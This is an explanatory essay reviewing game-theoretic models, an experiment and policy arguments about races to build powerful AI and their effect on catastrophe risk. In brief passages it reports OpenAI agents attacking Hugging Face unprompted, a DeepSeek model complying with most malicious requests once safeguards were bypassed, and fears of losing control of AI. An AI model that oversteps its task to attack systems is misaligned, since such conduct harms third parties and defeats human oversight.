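An early model came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, and described each team with three numbers:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI. Chance determines it, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- The safety level, *s*, is how careful the team chooses to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
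- Enmity, *e*, is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

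Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower win.

1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
2. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
3. If the follower overtakes with a safety level just below *s* − *d*, it expects almost *s* − *d*.
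4. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by lowering its own safety to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect more from overtaking (0.4) than from staying behind (0.3).

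The results also depend on how many teams there are and what they know. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when *µ* is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

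Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. For example, if *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can prepare only for an average race. When every team can see that the top two are nearly level, the leader must give up almost all its precautions to stay ahead.

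The leader in this model spends its whole lead on safety because it gains nothing by winning with a wider margin, whereas a real company can also use a lead to attract customers.

### Gan's race for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a numerical model of a race between three companies. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. AI becomes more dangerous as it improves, but safety knowledge grows every month and reduces the danger at all later stages.

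Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they decided together. One is a contest for a commercial prize, in which a company that arrives a year before its rivals multiplies its odds against each of them by 2.5. The other is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy the future profits of all three companies, but each considers only its own loss, so it bears only a third of the risk that its speed adds.

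Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. If the companies decided together, waiting would only postpone their profits, and they would accept a month that reduced the cumulative hazard by *r*, the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. (Cumulative hazard is the danger added up over time.) A company that is racing demands a reduction of:

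*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards speed. With three companies, a prize share of one half and a *κ* of 7.5 percent a month, each company requires about 8.3 percent, or 33 times what the companies would require if they acted together. The hazard externality multiplies *r* by *N*, and the contest accounts for the rest of the increase.

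| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
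| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table is the one that would maximise the companies' joint payoff. It does not account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, or for customers who would have to wait for better AI.

A promise by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one company alone slows to the level of that rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, the rivals might even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

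The White House Accord requires audits but sets no speed limit. In this model, it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Gan acknowledges that audits could lead to more safety work. But if all companies devoted 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With the same share devoted to safety under a common rule, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

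Gan finds that open source could slow AI down as much as a common rule. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its research created. Bostrom feared instead that openness would remove the lead a careful developer needs for safety work. Gan's result differs because it requires companies to publish everything at once, and a company that could hide even a little would have a reason to race again. He acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read what they publish.

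### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest in the model to produce that share. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that companies race this fast, and estimates how much a common rule would slow them.

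If racing carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing company then demands 6.9 times as much safety from a month of delay as the companies would if they acted together, down from 33 times. The contest also explains less of the difference between racing and the common rule, an average of 44 percent compared with 65 percent at the higher risk. The 65 percent is the average of two results, 91 percent if Gan removes the contest before the hazard externality and 39 percent if he removes it afterwards.

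Below a risk of about 12 percent, the calculation no longer works, because the hazard externality and the wish for earlier profits would by themselves make companies spend more than half their computing power on capability research. A contest for the prize is then not needed to explain the race. In surveys of AI researchers, typical estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should start from a higher figure than a general forecast, but many researchers would probably still consider 75 percent far too high.

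The length of the takeoff matters less, at least when it is long. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, companies don't choose the speed that Gan assumed in any contest.

The assumption that most favours delay is that safety knowledge grows with time. Gan set this growth so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a figure he also took from the AI Futures Project. If people learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only mean living longer with dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down even if they made the decision jointly.

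### When rivals slow down without an agreement

In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed and keeps to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the more capable company goes beyond what safety research can handle. After that, a disaster may end both companies' profits at any time.

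A company's profit grows at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. What happens depends on *λ*, roughly the average danger that the companies would face if they both raced from the safety limit:

| Danger | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | The companies race, and permanent pacing is unstable |
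| *λ* between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing is stable, but constant racing is not |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that each company gets when both race instead of keeping to the safe speed. If the danger is smaller than this, the companies would choose to race even if they decided jointly. If it is between the two limits, both would be better off keeping to the safe speed, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to race. If it is above the upper limit, a company that is ahead gains by waiting at the safety limit even if its rival never slows down, because the danger doesn't begin until the rival catches up.

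Companies can therefore slow down out of self-interest, without a law or an agreement, if the danger is great enough. At intermediate levels of danger, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A public promise or a joint statement could help, because it may persuade each company that the other will slow down too. Faster progress in safety research and patience about profits also make a slower pace easier to sustain.

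Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can develop a stronger model privately and deploy it after a delay. In the middle range, provided the danger never becomes too great, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build up a lead before its rival can respond. This is an argument for letting in outside evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, if those evaluators can tell rivals what is happening inside the companies.

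In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes races more dangerous because each team makes only one choice, so knowing a rival's position can only help it decide how much risk it needs to take. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can respond to each other, which lets them use the same knowledge to reward restraint and punish cheating. Their assumption seems closer to the present race, since AI companies make many decisions over several years.

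*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that greater danger does not deter anyone from racing. In its model, the risk of catastrophe is part of every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy its AI. The risk does not cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the leading company can lower it by slowing down.

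### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) analyses companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

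This model could explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it. But the same behaviour would make sense for a company that wanted profits and did not believe its warnings, so the behaviour is not evidence for the model.

The effect of limits on computing power also depends on the critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are few competitors, a company can use some of them to make its AI safer. In that case, a limit on chips could slow development but make the final system more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about a single company's restraint. If the company can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they should slow down too. Both models suggest that Anthropic's old promise to pause could have influenced its rivals at least a little, if they believed it.

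*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, found that competition beyond two rivals makes development safer. In its model, each competitor decides how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but the least restricted version may cross an unknown threshold and destroy everyone. With *N* equal competitors, the benefit of restricting slightly less than the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. When there are more competitors, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe is just as bad, so each competitor has less reason to take risks.

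In Polborn's model, two rivals are the most dangerous number only if the value of winning is less than the loss from a catastrophe. If winning is worth more, three rivals can be more dangerous than two. A single developer would be safer than two. If all the other competitors abandon their restrictions, the last careful one gains nothing by keeping its own, because the danger depends only on the most reckless competitor. The model is therefore a reason not to assume that each new company adds danger, but it does not show that competition is safe.

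The two results conflict because the models make different assumptions about the effect of a new competitor. In Polborn's model, a new competitor makes any one advantage less decisive and adds danger only if it is the most reckless. In the later model, it causes the other companies to move resources from safety to speed. Polborn's model therefore implies that a rivalry between two superpowers is more dangerous than a crowded industry, while the later model implies the opposite.

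In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Toby Ord also doubts that companies would compete until hardly any safety was left. With safety that low, they would all do better by drawing lots to decide who drops out, or by enforcing an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research. To reach these better outcomes, rivals would still have to find a way to trust each other, and AI companies that made such an agreement might face an antitrust suit.

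### An experiment with paid volunteers

People may not behave as models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each played against one other person, and both took the role of a company in a technology race. In every round they chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development:

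| Choice | Steps forward | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

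The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in both groups. The effect size, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread between people, was only 0.03. They also expected a separate test of people's willingness to gamble to predict how they played, but it did not.

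The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. The differences between this group and the other two were small to moderate, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32, so people responded to danger, but not much. Most choices in the 90 percent group were still unsafe, even though a winner who always chose the unsafe option would lose everything nine times out of ten.

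The researchers chose the analyses behind the other findings after seeing these results, so those findings need confirmation. The clearest is that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

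Players who fell behind also chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. The researchers put this finding in their paper's title, but the evidence for it is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with players less likely to choose another unsafe move the further behind they were. One difficulty is that people who prefer unsafe moves also tend to get ahead, which can hide any effect of falling behind.

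The experiment did not test the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the winner. The prize was also very small, at £2. The results show that ordinary people match a competitor's risk-taking when they bear the risk themselves. The managers of an AI company might be more careful, since they have more to lose and more time to think, or less careful, since other people would bear much of the harm.

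### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models assume that going faster makes AI more dangerous, so they cannot prove it. They calculate how strongly competitors would respond if it were true. If Amodei is right that weak AI systems teach researchers little about dangerous ones, slowing AI development early also delays some safety research. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out by assuming that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. Gan's main calculation also leaves it out, by assuming that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of AI.

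Most of the models also assume that competitors know how dangerous the technology is. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could calculate such a limit exactly, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right theory. AI companies' estimates of the danger differ by far more than three in a million. In Polborn's model, the competitor that most wants to win determines how reckless everyone is. In practice, competitors that see little danger could have the same influence, even if they want to win no more than others do.

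A catastrophe in these models usually comes without warning and ends the game. Real AI systems have already caused smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and these mostly harm the reputation of the company responsible. A company that expects to suffer from its own accidents has a selfish reason to be careful, and the hazard externality does not weaken that reason. Regulators, employees and cautious customers can give companies further reason to be careful, but the models leave out nearly all of them.

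Armstrong's model also leaves out war. The worst a losing team can do in the model is take fewer precautions with its own AI. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between countries, including that a rival might win and that the race might lead to war. A country might attack first if it feared that its opponent's AI could find its hidden submarines and missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate. A weaker country might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

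Researchers could measure at least one important assumption, the advantage of arriving first. In Gan's model, if the contest is half as decisive, the companies' research falls from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, they race as hard as they can and the risk rises to 81 percent. Arbel and Tokson expect a lead to be worth little, and Bing's market share supports them, since it hardly changed after Bing got a chatbot. That is only one case, and a search engine's users may be more loyal than an AI company's customers. Sales and market shares after each new model since 2023 would give a better estimate of the value of a few months' head start.

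## Arguments that leading the race makes AI safer, and the replies

Who wins the AI race and how they use their lead could affect safety, even if winning earns a company little. Many people who want the United States, or a careful company, to stay ahead give safety as a reason. Their critics reply that rushing causes much of the danger.

### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that once AI starts improving itself, it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. During that time, researchers may need to stop and check whether they can still control it. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could give up part of it by delaying for six months or moving a large share of its computers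 to safety research, while a country with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety".

He doubts that a treaty could provide the same time. Cold War arms control was stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more could not overwhelm the other. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated could win before anyone reacted. He would therefore offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

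A country can use its lead to slow down only if it knows roughly how far ahead it is. In 1960 the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union but believed it would soon have far fewer. A government that underestimates its position in AI in the same way will be too afraid to slow down.

The leader must also want to use its lead for safety. American AI companies have been ahead of Chinese ones for years and have mostly used the time to compete with each other. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Amodei's proposal of September 2026, to slow down without giving up the American lead, comes closest to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. If the companies or Congress adopted it, it would test Aschenbrenner's argument.

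Aschenbrenner also argues from history that the United States used its nuclear lead to build a system that limited the spread of the bomb. But Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, point out that the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and that the arms race after it brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when five countries already had the bomb. By then both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, so the treaty owed at least as much to this shared interest as to an American lead.

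### Whether democracies should get there first

A second argument is about who would use the technology. In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic observes that dictators have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that never refuse an order, so a dictator would no longer have to fear a coup or uprising. He prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes, and does not claim that Americans have the right values.

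Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

These are good reasons not to want the Chinese government to dominate the world with AI, but they are weaker support for the idea that an American lead would protect people in China. The Chinese government already uses face recognition against minorities in Xinjiang and does not need the world's best model to do so. The test results also concern misuse by customers, so they are little evidence about who could control a superintelligence. American companies have had trouble controlling much weaker systems.

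A democracy gains nothing by winning the race if it then loses control of its AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University that supports a "Free World" victory, concedes that existential risks would remain for any winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the rapid progress assumed in the case for racing would make this risk worse. AI could give one country a decisive advantage over other nuclear powers, they say, only if it improved too fast for them to catch up or interfere. Researchers would then have very little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working.

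They accept that a government might still choose to build superintelligence, and give an example with invented numbers. In it, the United States believes that its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which will then either escape control or give China dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead. But holding back would be better if haste raised the American risk above 20 percent, or if American restraint made China much less likely to build. The argument for a democratic lead therefore depends heavily on how much danger haste adds and how China would respond to restraint.

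A superintelligence that obeyed its owners could still destroy the democracy that built it, because the few people in charge would have the same tireless police that Aschenbrenner fears in China. Amodei seems to recognise this danger in his June 2026 essay, which treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which refused to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, suggests that the danger is plausible. A secret, hurried project would deny courts and legislatures the time and information they need to restrain the people in charge.

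### What competitors copy

Amodei's own argument for being at the frontier is the "race to the top", in which competitors copy a careful company's practices.

Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies and bringing in outside evaluators, but these measures were fairly easy to adopt. Promises that could make a company fall behind in the race have not lasted as well, and Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause.

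*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their plans to manage extreme risks from future AI. Anthropic came first with a D, Google DeepMind received a D−, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek all failed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and probably grades strictly. Its ranking supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its competitors, but most of them failed even after four years of Anthropic's example.

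Amodei partly concedes that competition is not enough, since in September he called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's evaluators. A careful company's commercial success also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a competitor adopted a burdensome practice, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research, without pressure from a law or a scandal.

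### Chips in waiting

Some people think delaying AI would make its arrival more sudden. If developers stopped training larger models while factories kept making chips, unused computing power would build up, and developers could use it all at once when they resumed. Specialists call this a compute overhang. Sam Altman cited it in early 2023 as a reason to think building AGI sooner would be safer.

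If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and developers paused for four years, they could then train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the pause, people would have had time to study and adapt to the models at each doubling.

But companies buy chips because better models bring in customers and investors, so a long pause would probably reduce orders. If the stock of chips grew by 40 percent a year instead of doubling, the jump after four years would be less than fourfold. Building AI sooner also leads companies to accumulate chips sooner. If someone then discovers a much more efficient way to train models, there will be more hardware to run it on, and the jump will be larger.

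People would go on using the existing models during a pause, so demand for chips would continue and some overhang is likely. The overhang would matter after a pause of several years, but hardly at all after the waits that Amodei wants Congress to impose. With the stock of chips doubling every year, a 75-day wait adds only about 15 percent to it. When a longer pause ended, a government could also limit how much larger the next models could be.

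*Against racing to AGI* rejects racing but describes a related argument that advanced AI may be able to do safety research, so slower development would also delay that help. OpenAI once planned to build a human-level automated researcher for this purpose. But people would still have to check the work of a system they did not yet trust, and a race leaves less time for checking.

### The Manhattan Trap

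Katzke and Futerman direct their 2024 paper at people who want an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They accept the assumptions behind the proposal, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

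1. China does not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to hurry.
2. The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because such a project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
3. China thinks it has a good chance of winning. The race is then so close that nobody has time to spend on safety.

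The third case is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because the lead he wants for safety is also what might provoke an attack. He recognized this danger and hoped that a generous offer to China would prevent an attack. But the offer would work only if China believed that a country about to gain total military superiority would keep its promises.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. These are the payoffs to one country in each case, using illustrative numbers from *Against racing to AGI* for the prisoner's dilemma and from Katzke and Futerman for the trust dilemma:

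| | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Trust dilemma, rival holds back | Trust dilemma, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the rival in the trust dilemma holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

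The result depends on the low value they give to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, a country would need to be 67 percent sure of its rival. Leaders who expect to control a superintelligence may value winning alone more highly than their citizens do. Inspectors can reassure a government that its rival is not cheating, but they can't persuade it that victory would be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

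Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. That looks less likely in 2026. Companies build their largest data centres for commercial models and use those models to help develop the next ones, so an inspector could find a data centre without knowing which kind of project it was for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In their 2025 scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so it does not try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the attacks could escalate from hacking to secretly corrupting a model, and then to destroying data centres or chip factories. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and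 could stop it.

The same paper lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of German nuclear research in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The German and North Korean cases are not encouraging. Germany scaled back its nuclear weapons research in 1942, before Allied saboteurs damaged its heavy-water supply in February 1943, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the cyberattacks.

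Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If they are right, the threat would be least believable early on, when it could prevent a race at little risk, and most believable when carrying it out could start a war. Better security against theft, which Aschenbrenner wants, could also weaken deterrence by making a laboratory harder to watch and sabotage.

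### Giving up safety rules to stay ahead

Many American politicians who want to win the race draw a simpler conclusion, which is to remove regulations. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether it would make a country safer even if the race is real. He thinks it would have to meet three conditions:

- The lead it produces must last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
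- Regulation must slow innovation substantially. He cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- The lead must add more to security than weaker oversight takes away. He expects deregulation to make it easier for small groups to develop biological weapons, which would threaten every country.

The first figure may exaggerate how far China has caught up, because models' scores bunch together near the top of a test. Environmental rules are also an imperfect comparison. A duty to report test results might be only a small burden on an AI company, but a compulsory wait delays it by design. Abiri's argument therefore supports keeping tests and reports more strongly than it supports limiting the speed of development.

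Rendall and colleagues warn of losing control of AI as well as of defeat and war. They recommend sharing safety research even if the rivalry continues, since no country benefits when its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing would be more difficult with AI because some safety methods also make better products, as OpenAI found when it used one to build ChatGPT.

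### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Paul Scharre objected to the term "arms race" in 2021 because military spending on AI was far too small to fit the usual definition. He was right, but a definition based on military budgets can exclude a competition in which companies spend most of the money.

Another objection is to the word "race" itself, because it implies a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* reserves the word for a contest for total dominance and notes that countries are not in a "GDP race". Anthropic also says the word wrongly suggests a finish line, although the company hopes to "lock in" an American lead. Whether there is a finish line matters for policy because a country that can catch up later has less reason to take a desperate risk now. But companies can feel pressure to hurry even without one, as Google did after ChatGPT appeared.

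*Against Aschenbrenner* warns more strongly about the effect of such language, arguing that Aschenbrenner's account of national danger makes the world it describes more likely. The claim is plausible if each government listens to the other, but it is hard to test because the two countries were rivals before anyone called AI a race.

### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Some critics reject the premise that AI could become so powerful. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", and he suspects that companies and defence contractors exaggerate the danger for profit. He argues that computers do not care about anything and that war depends on human judgement. He worries more that officials will trust AI too much, and that there will be a financial crisis if investors lose confidence in it.

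Lindsay's practical worries are reasonable, but an AI system can be dangerous without caring about anything. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers train AI to pursue complex strategies, whether or not it is conscious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to. In November 2025, Lindsay called it "a big if" whether AI could improve itself without people. Less than a year later, Amodei reported that AI across the industry was starting to build its own successors.

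The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues discuss, has a narrower doubt. He thinks countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, the first country to build a superintelligence could not dominate the others, and the main military reason for racing would disappear. Katzke and Futerman would also lose much of their reason to expect a preventive war, since they borrowed the assumption of a decisive advantage from the people they criticise. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, because an AI system could do enormous damage without being able to disarm a nuclear power.
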